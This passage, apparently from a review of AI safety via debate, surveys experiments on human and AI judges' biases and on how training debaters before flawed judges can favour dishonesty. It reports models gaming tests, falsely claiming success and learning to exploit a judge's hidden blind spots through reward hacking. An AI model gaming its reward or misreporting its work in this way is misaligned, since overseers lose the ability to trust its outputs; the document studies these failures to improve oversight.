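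Experimenters can tell a truth-neutral bias from a falsehood-favouring one by giving the same rhetorical help to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. If the help raises accuracy by *a* points when the true side has it and lowers accuracy by *b* points when the false side has it, and each side has it in half the debates, average accuracy changes by (*a* − *b*)/2. This change is zero under a truth-neutral bias and negative under a falsehood-favouring one.

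Prior beliefs need a different test because a judge who is already convinced of an answer favours whoever defends it, which helps the honest debater if the answer is right and the liar if it is wrong. Experimenters therefore have to look at judges who start out right separately from those who start out wrong.

### What careful judges got wrong

Under good conditions, people judge debates fairly well. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) collected 154 debates between people about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters had the full text and could show the judge short verified quotations. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, belonged to a university debate team. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% in consultancy, where a human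 adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a very good judge would have reached about 92.5%.

They also went through the wrong verdicts, of which there were about 24, and noted what had gone wrong in each. One verdict could have several causes. The most relevant were:

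| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The liar played to a false intuition of the judge | 29% |
| The judge stopped after a single round | 25% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% |

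Some of these mistakes have simple remedies. Requiring judges to hear at least two rounds, for example, would deal with the early stops. False intuitions are more worrying because they look like a bias that favours falsehood, and they contributed to about seven wrong verdicts, or nearly 5% of all the debates. But the researchers looked for causes only where the verdict was wrong, so they would have missed any debates where the same kind of intuition helped the honest debater win. The study therefore can't show whether any of these mistakes favours falsehood overall.

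Judges were also overconfident. When they gave an answer at least 95% probability, they were right 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano had thought that some honest arguments would need a judge who is 99% confident at a leaf, and these judges' confidence was not reliable enough for that.

Two features of the study probably kept the error rate low. The judges began with almost no opinion, putting the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, so Michael and colleagues could not test the effect of strong prior views. The judges also learned the right answer after every debate, so they could improve. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed stronger dishonest strategies.

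### Rewriting one side of a detective story

Persuasion by style was rare among those errors, but nobody had set out to produce it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tried to produce it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four short detective stories with known solutions and had AI models argue over six turns, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent character whom many readers of the original story had suspected. They then rewrote one side's speeches to keep returning to an opening fact (anchoring), use technical-sounding language, rely on logical fallacies, or just be longer. Half of the rewrites favored the true side and half favored the false side. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates.

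Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story behind it, and picked the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. A right answer earned a small bonus. Of the 297 who read a debate with one side rewritten, 58.6% picked the rewritten side, which is 8.6 points more than an even split (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but each was compatible with no effect, and there was no evidence that any technique worked better than another. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason from the story, so some readers who preferred them may have been responding to that reason rather than to the length.

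The published counts suggest that rewriting a side's arguments helped it about equally whether it was defending the truth or the falsehood. Judges were right in about 51% of the original debates. They were right about 60% of the time when the rewritten side was defending the truth and about 43% when it was defending the falsehood, so average accuracy in the rewritten debates was again about 51%. But only 72 people judged the original debates, so the comparison of averages has a margin of about 13 points either way. The study was large enough to detect an advantage for the rewritten side, but it could easily have missed a moderate bias towards falsehood.

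In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted, the rewriting multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. If the same effect held for a judge who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a liar who used such a technique unopposed would cut the judge's accuracy to about 68% and the honest advantage from 0.50 to 0.35. Honesty would still be the better strategy, but the liar would win more often than not on questions where the judge would otherwise be right less than about 59% of the time. A truth-neutral bias that only one side exploits therefore does the most damage on close questions.

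The figure of 8.6 points is not a general estimate of how far rhetoric moves people, for reasons that pull in opposite directions:

- **Selection.** Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI models acting as judges. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise wrote a new version. If people and models are susceptible to similar things, this makes the effect larger than a typical attempt would produce.
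- **No reply.** The other side's speeches stayed exactly as they were in the original debate. Nobody pointed out that an argument was fallacious or that the technical terms added nothing. The experiment therefore measured the manipulation without debate's main defence against it.
- **No training.** The models followed instructions to use a certain style. Training them to win over human judges might produce something much more effective.

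### Misleading stories and the order of speakers

The low accuracy in the original debates matters as much as the effect of rewriting them. Judges were right 51% of the time, so an honest debater had almost no advantage over a liar even before the debates were manipulated. Accuracy also varied widely between stories. Among the 242 people whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, it was 72%, 66% and 51% on three of the stories and 29% on the fourth. Most judges made the same wrong choice on the fourth story, a larger systematic error than any the rewriting produced.

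The story of a stolen necklace shows how this can happen. An innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with large pockets, and many judges reasoned that he could have hidden the necklace there. The clue to the real thief was a set of heel marks in the carpet. Judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right 85% of the time on this story, and the others only 25%. A false lead like the pockets helps only the liar, so falling for one is closer to a falsehood-favouring bias than the four styles are. The experimenters made such leads likely by choosing innocent suspects whom readers already distrusted, and four stories are too few to show how common they would be elsewhere. Relying on physical evidence does not always help, since judges who did so in the story about a missing quarterback were right less often than the others (63% against 76%).

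Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which they interpret as an advantage for the first speaker. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may simply have been harder. The results from the six AI judges are weak evidence against that explanation. On the original debates, they were right in 5 of 12 cases when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so the second pair was not harder for them. Settling the matter would require debating the same story in both orders. If people do favour the first speaker, the bias is truth-neutral and easy to cancel, either by holding each debate in both orders or by having both sides open at the same time, as Michael and colleagues did.

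### Noticing the manipulation was not enough

After giving their verdicts, 55% of judges who had read a rewritten debate reported noticing biased argument, compared with 49% of those who had read an original one. Only 30% correctly named the rewritten side, and 11% also recognised the technique. Judges who said they were familiar with the technique chose the side that used it just as often as those who did not.

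Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side had chosen it less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). When the manipulative side is honest about half the time, distrusting it loses about as many correct verdicts as it saves. It is also uncertain whether noticing the manipulation made judges reject that side, because the questions came after the verdict. Some judges may have decided against a side first and called it biased afterwards.

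The judges who were most confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time, so a developer would have gained nothing here by keeping only the confident verdicts as training data.

### Judges who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges' prior beliefs. In the study, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Participants answered before and after a three-round debate, in which they read the arguments of two copies of GPT-4o defending opposing answers and questioned them. There were 448 of these debates and 448 consultancies, which used a single copy.

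Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0% after 61.4%. The gain from debate was about seven points in both groups. Working back from the published figures, one can also see how often people changed their minds in each direction:

| Judges and method | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 43% | 13% |
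| Mainstream, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 49% | 25% |

Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as a lone adviser did, but it protected right answers better, especially among people with mainstream views. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, those people abandoned a right answer in 60% of the sessions they had begun with one. Having an opponent rebut a persuasive falsehood seems to make a large difference.

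Rahman and colleagues recorded people's first answers, so their study can show whether debate moves people towards the truth or away from it. Debate overturned wrong first answers about three times as often as right ones, so on these claims it moved people towards the truth on balance. If people had merely clung to their first answers, the two rates would have been equal. People still kept more than half of their wrong answers after the debate.

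The study is a weaker test of opposed beliefs than it seems. Before any debate, the mainstream group was right 64% of the time and the sceptics 62%. Scepticism about COVID-19 policy or vaccines apparently had little to do with whether someone could judge a specific claim, such as how well cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges whose whole outlook would lead them to the wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tied its questions more closely to the judges' general beliefs, about half of which were false, and still found that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate.

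The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment also did not know what each human judge believed, so they could not tailor their arguments.

### Trust in the model's own answer

A judge may also lean towards an answer just because an AI system gave it. Recchia and colleagues first found signs of this in data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, which looked like successful oversight. But on the general-knowledge questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one.

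Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody catches a mistake in the model's reasoning. The evidence for it is indirect, since harder questions might also lead to longer conversations and more errors. In the part of the experiment that used long stories, where participants could not have known the answer beforehand, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy.

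They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting freely with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. People who also read a single-turn debate, with one short argument for each answer, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Judges would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's answer.

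People had more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking the answer online. Half also received research suggestions from the model. Both groups were right about as often as the model, 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without.

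When the model was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after their research, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Their written comments suggest that this happened because several found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as confirmation, although they lacked the knowledge to recognise a contradiction or to know where to look for one. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the questions the model got wrong thought that only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

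This bias favours whatever the model says, so it pushes judges toward the right answer on the 36 questions the model answered correctly and toward the wrong answer on the other 12. Reporting the two sets separately makes the harm detectable. Someone who always deferred to this model would be right on 75% of the questions but wrong on all 12 for which the developer needed a human check.

How much this matters for debate depends on whether the judge knows or can guess which answer the model would give if asked directly. Two copies of the model arguing for opposite answers do not by themselves reveal this, but a judge who has an idea of the model's answer may side with it before the debate begins. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several turns, and they say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They recommend that experimenters show judges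 the model's usual answer first, to test whether a protocol can overcome this kind of trust.

### No study has varied the amount of error

To tell gradual failure from threshold failure, experimenters would have to expose judges to several known levels of error and measure accuracy at each, which none of these studies did. Liu and colleagues compared only one strength of manipulation with none, so their 8.6-point shift is equally compatible with doubling the manipulation adding another 8 points or another 30. The other experimenters did not vary their judges' existing mistakes and beliefs.

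Rahman and colleagues come closest to a graded result, having sorted people by their confidence before the debate. Among those who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of people with low confidence, 50.0% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with strong confidence. The decline looks steady, but three points are too few to rule out a sharp drop between them. The researchers also did not assign the confidence levels, so the firmly held errors may have been about harder claims.

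The error rates from these debates can't be used as ε in the theorems either. People gave the wrong verdict in 16% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, 30% of the debates about COVID-19 and about half of the debates about detective stories. In each case the judge decided the whole question, and no rule had narrowed the debate to a leaf. A wrong verdict could come from the judge, a weak honest debater or a bad question. The theorems and the tree model start from the judge's error rate on leaf questions, and none of these experiments measured both that rate and the verdicts in the same debates.

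## Does accuracy fall smoothly as the judge gets weaker?

When the judges are AI models, experimenters can keep the debaters the same and swap in a weaker or stronger judge, which nobody has yet done with human judges. A weaker model tends to make more mistakes of every kind, so swapping judges is only a rough substitute for adding systematic errors in known amounts. Still, it can show whether accuracy declines steadily as the judge gets worse, or stays about the same and then drops.

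In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judge could not read, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) added mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate's advantage on these was smaller. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this to mean that some of the early success came from debaters giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking. Later experiments have compared many more judges, let debaters choose which side to argue, and examined how judges use the arguments they read.

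### Thirteen judges on one scale

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested the widest range of judges. Thirteen language models took turns as debaters and as judge. The debaters defended opposing answers for three rounds, then the judge picked a winner without access to any source text. The study drew 20 questions from each of four sets, which covered common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, long stories and formal logic.

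Each model received two ratings on the Elo scale that chess players use, one for judging and one for debating. If the judge's rating exceeds the debaters' by D points, the judge is right with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A judge with a 200-point lead is right 76% of the time, one with a 100-point lead is right 64% of the time, and one with no lead is right half the time. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a line with up to three pieces: flat while a model is too weak to play the game at all, then rising, then flat again once further ability stops helping. They chose which pieces to use for each game with a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

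On three of the four question sets, the judging rating rose with general ability while the debating rating stayed flat, so success depended on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters'. Engels and colleagues had expected the debating rating to stay flat because debate sets the two sides against each other. On the yes-or-no questions, both ratings stayed mostly flat.

A straight line in ratings corresponds to a smooth curve in accuracy, so accuracy appears to fall gradually. But the experiment could easily have missed a sudden drop. None of the fitted shapes contains a jump, and with only 20 questions, a judge who gets 15 right could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 51% and 91%. The ratings also average over questions, which would hide sudden drops that happen at a different level of judge ability for each question.

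Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain of debates would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

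### The same debates before a stronger judge

Elasky and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same transcripts to two judges, one smaller than the debaters and one as large. One model, the proposer, wrote programs for 976 competitive-programming problems. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether each program was right and why, and the two then exchanged speeches. In consultancy, the proposer defended the program without a critic. Each judge then decided whether each program was correct.

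| What the judge read | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The program and its defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The program and the critic's opening statement | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights performance on correct and incorrect programs equally, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. The larger judge did much better on the program alone. With a critic, the two judges did equally well, so debate scores were flat over this range. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 with the smaller judge to 0.033 with the larger one because consultancy improved. The lead also depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt raised the smaller judge's consultancy score to 0.774 and cut the lead to 0.073.

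Elasky and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison, without swapping the judge, on four other pairs of debater and judge. Two of these pairs were tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairs and made no detectable difference on the other two. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers that it rejected hardly changed. A developer would rather reduce the first kind of error than the second, because accepting wrong answers trains a model to produce more of them.

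In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program treated some impossible totals as possible. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the total can never be below 2*n* − 1. The judge rederived this bound, tried a total of 3 with three nodes, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

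In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge made a table of checks that listed a special case for *n* = 0, which the program didn't have, and confidently dismissed the objection. In a sample of correct verdicts from that pair of models, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 82% of them under consultancy but only 31% under debate. Having a critic seems to have made this judge less careful.

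Elasky and colleagues summarise these results in their online account as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach. It is hard to say where that threshold would lie. One judge that benefited from debate could solve only 12.5% of its logic puzzles unaided, while the two that did not benefit could solve 52% and 59% of their programming problems. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they also conclude in the paper that raw ability does not predict which judges benefit. The predictor was whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. On the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had no such advantage and the judge also checked less, so we cannot tell from five pairs which of the two mattered. Elasky and colleagues also swapped the judge on the pair with the smallest models, but did not report the scores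 because the new judge's output so often broke down into repetition. The flat curve therefore comes from a single comparison of two judges.

The flat part of the curve also depends on a cooperative critic. On the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. The critic could agree with the proposer and did not have to defend a falsehood, and its mistakes were mostly failures to object. A judge whose verdicts follow the critic's this closely does well under those conditions regardless of its own ability. It might do badly with a critic that has learned to call correct work wrong, like the one in the mathematics runs described at the start.

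### Two judges with the same score

If a model's unaided ability determined how well it judges debates, two models with the same unaided score should judge about equally well. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They selected 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The two models debated for five turns before a much weaker judge. The table gives the judge's accuracy alone and after the debate. GPQA and SuperGPQA are sets of graduate-level questions, and frontier models did even worse on Humanity's Last Exam.

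| Debaters and questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | after debate | Gemma-3-4B alone | after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 24.6% | 63.9% | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Same, SuperGPQA | 18.3% | 68.3% | 14.4% | 52.0% |
| Same, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4% | 34.7% | 20.5% | 44.3% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, GPQA | 22.8% | 69.2% | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Same, SuperGPQA | 18.1% | 41.7% | 18.1% | 46.2% |
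| Same, Humanity's Last Exam | 17.5% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 41.3% |

Working alone, both judges were right on 22.8% of the GPQA questions that GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 debated. After reading the debates, one was right on 69.2% and the other on 46.8%. The effect of harder questions also varied with the judge. With the first pair of debaters, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy halved between SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, while Gemma's fell by eight points. With the second pair, GPT-4o-mini's largest drop came one question set earlier. Each figure has a margin of roughly 8 to 12 points, and the question sets differ in more than difficulty, but the results clearly do not follow a single curve.

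Several figures are below 50% even though one of the two debaters was always right. The debates may have misled the judges, but the judges may also have been free to pick an option that neither debater defended. On average, judges were less accurate with debate (49.2%) than when shown two independent arguments (57.0%).

Jiang and colleagues' own method makes the judge's ability nearly irrelevant. The two models look for the point on which they disagree and may change their answers, and the judge then reads the result. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Average accuracy was 62.1%. The method's lead over debate came from the weaker judges. With the first pair of debaters, it beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge and trailed by about three points with stronger ones. It also depends on the assumption that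 both models look for the truth, which debate's zero-sum reward was meant to make unnecessary.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on their COVID-19 claims and a set of climate claims, and found another difference between strong and weak judges. GPT-4o did better with a strong adviser and worse with a weak one, while a much smaller model was swayed about equally by both. Debate protected the smaller model in particular from bad advice.

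### When a few checks make the judge worse

Giving the judge more information made it less accurate in a small experiment that one researcher posted online in 2026. The debates concerned three invented worlds, each with a page of history and politics that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge could ask another model whether the page supported a statement, and that model was instructed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

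| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge (70 billion parameters) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller judge (8 billion parameters) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The larger judge lost more than four times as many debates with one check as with none, a rise well beyond chance. The smaller judge's losses also rose, but not well beyond chance. The recovery at 20 checks is less certain, because that column has only 39 debates and the others have 318. If the liar's true chance of winning were still 5.3%, the judge would lose none of 39 debates about one time in eight.

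The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. The larger judge was usually misled by a wrong answer to a check. For example, it checked whether the page stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The page mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the answer should have been "not addressed". The checking model returned "no", which discredited an honest debater who was right on the substance. The smaller judge more often checked a statement by the liar that was true but irrelevant, and treated the "yes" as support for the liar's whole case.

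The second mistake would be easy to make in the drug-trial debate, because two of the dishonest debater's three sub-claims were true. A judge who used a single check to ask whether the investigators had assigned patients at random would hear "yes" and learn nothing about the missing patients. Without checks, the judge has to weigh the arguments against each other, but a judge with one check may be tempted to base the verdict on the one fact it confirms. Being able to verify claims therefore helps only if the judge also picks claims that matter and reads the answers correctly, and a judge who improves in one of these respects may become less accurate overall. In the original debate protocol, the opponent rather than the judge decides which claim to test. That rule might have prevented many of the smaller judge's mistakes, though the experiment didn't include it.

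### Two reasons to do worse on harder questions

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why accuracy can fall on harder questions, with very different consequences. Judges might find the debates harder to follow without making systematic errors that reward dishonesty. Or the advantage of arguing for the truth might shrink, so that debaters on both sides turn to whatever persuades the judge.

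We can distinguish these cases by having the judge decide each question several times, but not by measuring average accuracy, which was 80% for both of the judges described at the start. Suppose accuracy on hard questions is 60%. If the judge has a 60% chance of being right on each question, the majority of eleven independent judgments would be right about 75% of the time. If the judge is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time.

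Recchia and colleagues built five datasets for studying the problem but ran no debates. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Each contains correct and flawed solutions, most of them with notes on where the error lies or what it is. The notes let an experimenter check whether a winning debater pointed to the real flaw or made one up, and whether the judge was right for the right reason.

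Their tests of AI models show that the last distinction matters. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what was wrong with the flawed ones. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a bad reason. The best model identified the actual mistake in 40% of these arguments. Human experts did so in 26%, partly because they often disagreed about what the mistake was. A judge can therefore often reach the right verdict without finding the errors that should decide it. If the judge relies on surface cues, its accuracy could fall sharply on harder questions where those cues no longer match the truth, and no one could foresee this from its earlier scores.

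### Weak judges and biased judges

Weakness alone does not push a judge's accuracy below 50%, because a judge who understands nothing picks one of two answers at random and is right half the time. Jiang and colleagues build this assumption into their theorem about weak judges, and it is why the oversight estimates of Engels and colleagues level off near 50%. Systematic errors can push accuracy below 50%. In the tree model with one sound reply to each challenge, a judge who was right on 99.9% of the leaves ruled against a true claim in about 64% of ten-round debates, because the opponent could steer towards the mistakes. None of the curves above can therefore be read as accuracy plotted against the judge error rate ε.

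Giving a model judge a known bias is also difficult. Carro and colleagues tried this by instructing AI judges to hold certain beliefs, and got mixed results. They acknowledge that the judges may have been balancing conflicting instructions instead of revising a belief. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results concern average cases, not the claims an adversary would choose.

Model judges may also make different mistakes than people do. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how models and people rated debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people did, and two small models matched human ratings better than GPT-4o did. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, a clinician scored 0.55 at telling flawed answers from correct ones, while the best model scored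 0.94. Experimenters could look for a weaker model that matches the clinician's score, but it might misjudge different answers. If so, seeing a debater learn to exploit the model's mistakes would tell them little about how easily it could exploit the clinician's.

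## What happens when debaters are trained to win before a flawed judge?

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. During training, each verdict changes how debaters argue next time. Training favours whichever strategy wins more often, even by a small margin, so a slight increase in the judge's errors may lead debaters to abandon honesty almost entirely.

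### From accuracy to incentive

A simple invented model shows how this could happen. A debater chooses between an honest and a dishonest strategy and starts out using each half the time. Let a be the honest advantage. A standard learning rule multiplies the odds of honest play by exp(ηa) at each step of training, where η sets the speed of learning. After t steps, the share of honest play is

1 / (1 + exp(−a/τ)), where τ = 1/(ηt).

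The number τ measures the randomness left in the debater's choice, and it shrinks as training goes on. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, which stops τ from shrinking to zero.

| Honest debater beats dishonest one | Honest advantage a | Honest play, short training (τ = 0.1) | Honest play, long training (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +10 points | 73% | over 99.9% |
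| 52% | +4 points | 60% | 98% |
| 51% | +2 points | 55% | 88% |
| 49% | −2 points | 45% | 12% |
| 48% | −4 points | 40% | 2% |

When verdict accuracy falls from 52% to 48%, honest play after long training falls from 98% to 2%. Training therefore turns a gradual loss of accuracy into an abrupt loss of honesty at the point where honest and dishonest strategies win equally often.

The model assumes that the debater tries both strategies often enough to compare them, and that a stays fixed while it learns. The assumption that it starts with an even split between the strategies matters less. At a = −4 points and τ = 0.01, a debater that started out 99% honest would still be honest 64% of the time, but only 3% of the time after twice as much training. If the debater practises against copies of itself, the two strategies' chances of winning differ by only half of a, because copies using the same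 strategy win equally often. Learning then takes twice as long, but honesty stops being the better strategy at the same point.

The model also treats all questions as alike. Suppose instead that there are five equally common kinds of question, with honest advantages of 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points, and that a new bias in the judge takes the same number of points off each. With τ = 0.01, the result depends on whether the debater can tell the kinds apart:

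| Points lost to the bias | Honest play if it cannot tell them apart | Honest play if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 12 | 95% | 61% |
| 17 | 12% | 41% |

A debater that cannot tell the kinds of question apart responds to the average advantage across them and switches from honesty to dishonesty almost all at once. A debater that can tell them apart becomes dishonest on one kind after another, so its average honesty declines in steps. It also starts lying sooner, while honesty still wins on average.

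### When one side uses a bias, and when both do

The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured in readers of detective-story debates could turn a small honest advantage into a disadvantage. If only the opponent gained that much, an honest debater who would otherwise win 55% of debates would win about 46%. The honest advantage would fall from +10 points to about −7, and at τ = 0.01 honest play would fall from over 99.9% to below 0.1%.

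But training also rewards an honest debater for using the bias. If the bias helps true and false answers equally and both sides use it, the honest debater again wins 55% of debates. Training would then produce debaters who defend true answers in a manipulative style.

The honest debater can keep winning over half the time even if it gains less from the style than the liar does. If the liar gains 8.6 points, the honest debater has to gain more than 3.6. With a gain of only 3 points, it would win 49.4% of debates, and long training would favour lying. The honest debater could gain too little from fallacies, for example, because they are hard to use while arguing honestly. A ban on manipulative style carries a similar risk, since if only honest debaters followed it, they would again win just 46% of debates.

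Rhetoric on both sides may also distract the judge from the merits. If this lowered the honest debater's chance of winning from 55% to 51%, training would still favour honesty but would take about five times as long to reach the same share of honest play.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

In the cases so far, the debaters already knew about the judge's bias. Debaters can also learn to exploit mistakes that nobody knew about, because training makes rare behaviour common if the judge likes it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same pressure in AI research.

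Another invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A model trains on a judge's approval, without an opponent. At the start, 70% of its answers are correct, 28% contain ordinary mistakes, and 2% contain a kind of mistake that this judge almost always misses. The judge approves 95% of the correct answers, 10% of those with ordinary mistakes and 98% of those with hidden mistakes. Under the same learning rule as before, training has this effect:

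| Training | Judge approves | Actually correct | Judge is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% | 8% |
| τ = 0.1 | 95% | 96% | 8% |
| τ = 0.01 | 96% | 64% | 39% |
| τ = 0.005 | 98% | 8% | 91% |

At first, training removes the ordinary mistakes and accuracy rises. After that, debaters can learn only from the three-point gap between 95% and 98%, which favors hidden mistakes, so these come to dominate. The judge's accuracy on each kind of answer hasn't changed, but its error rate on the answers debaters now give has risen from 8% to 91%.

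An opponent could prevent this without exposing most of the hidden mistakes. It would only have to bring their approval rate below 95%, so that correct answers are approved more often. But an opponent can also persuade the judge to reject correct answers. If approval of correct answers fell to 85%, the opponent would have to push approval of hidden mistakes below 85%. Whether debate helps therefore depends on how much the opponent lowers approval of each kind of answer.

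Current models already behave in ways that this kind of training could select for. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but that may change on tasks that people cannot check, especially if reviewers must get through a lot of AI-written research quickly.

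### Training with and without an opponent

An early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win. The experimenters assigned each debater a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't test whether training leads debaters to choose true answers.

Google DeepMind tested this more directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward, and reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started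 slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. One model learned both roles. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, and with an answer checker in place of the judge.

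Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while her reward kept rising. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. With the answer checker, she reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and perfect feedback. The evidence for the higher peak is fairly weak because it comes from three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the answer checker, and the statistical analysis counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers put more weight on the absence of a decline with Bob.

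Training without Bob looked much like the invented example. Alice learned several ways to make wrong answers persuasive, and one of them appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate may appear protective partly because its training was slower. The researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she may have had less time to discover the judge's weaknesses. However, when they matched debaters from different stages of training against each other, they found that neither Alice nor Bob clearly improved after about 40% of the run. This makes it less likely that debate only delayed Alice's discovery of those weaknesses, though a run that trained her equally hard would be a better test.

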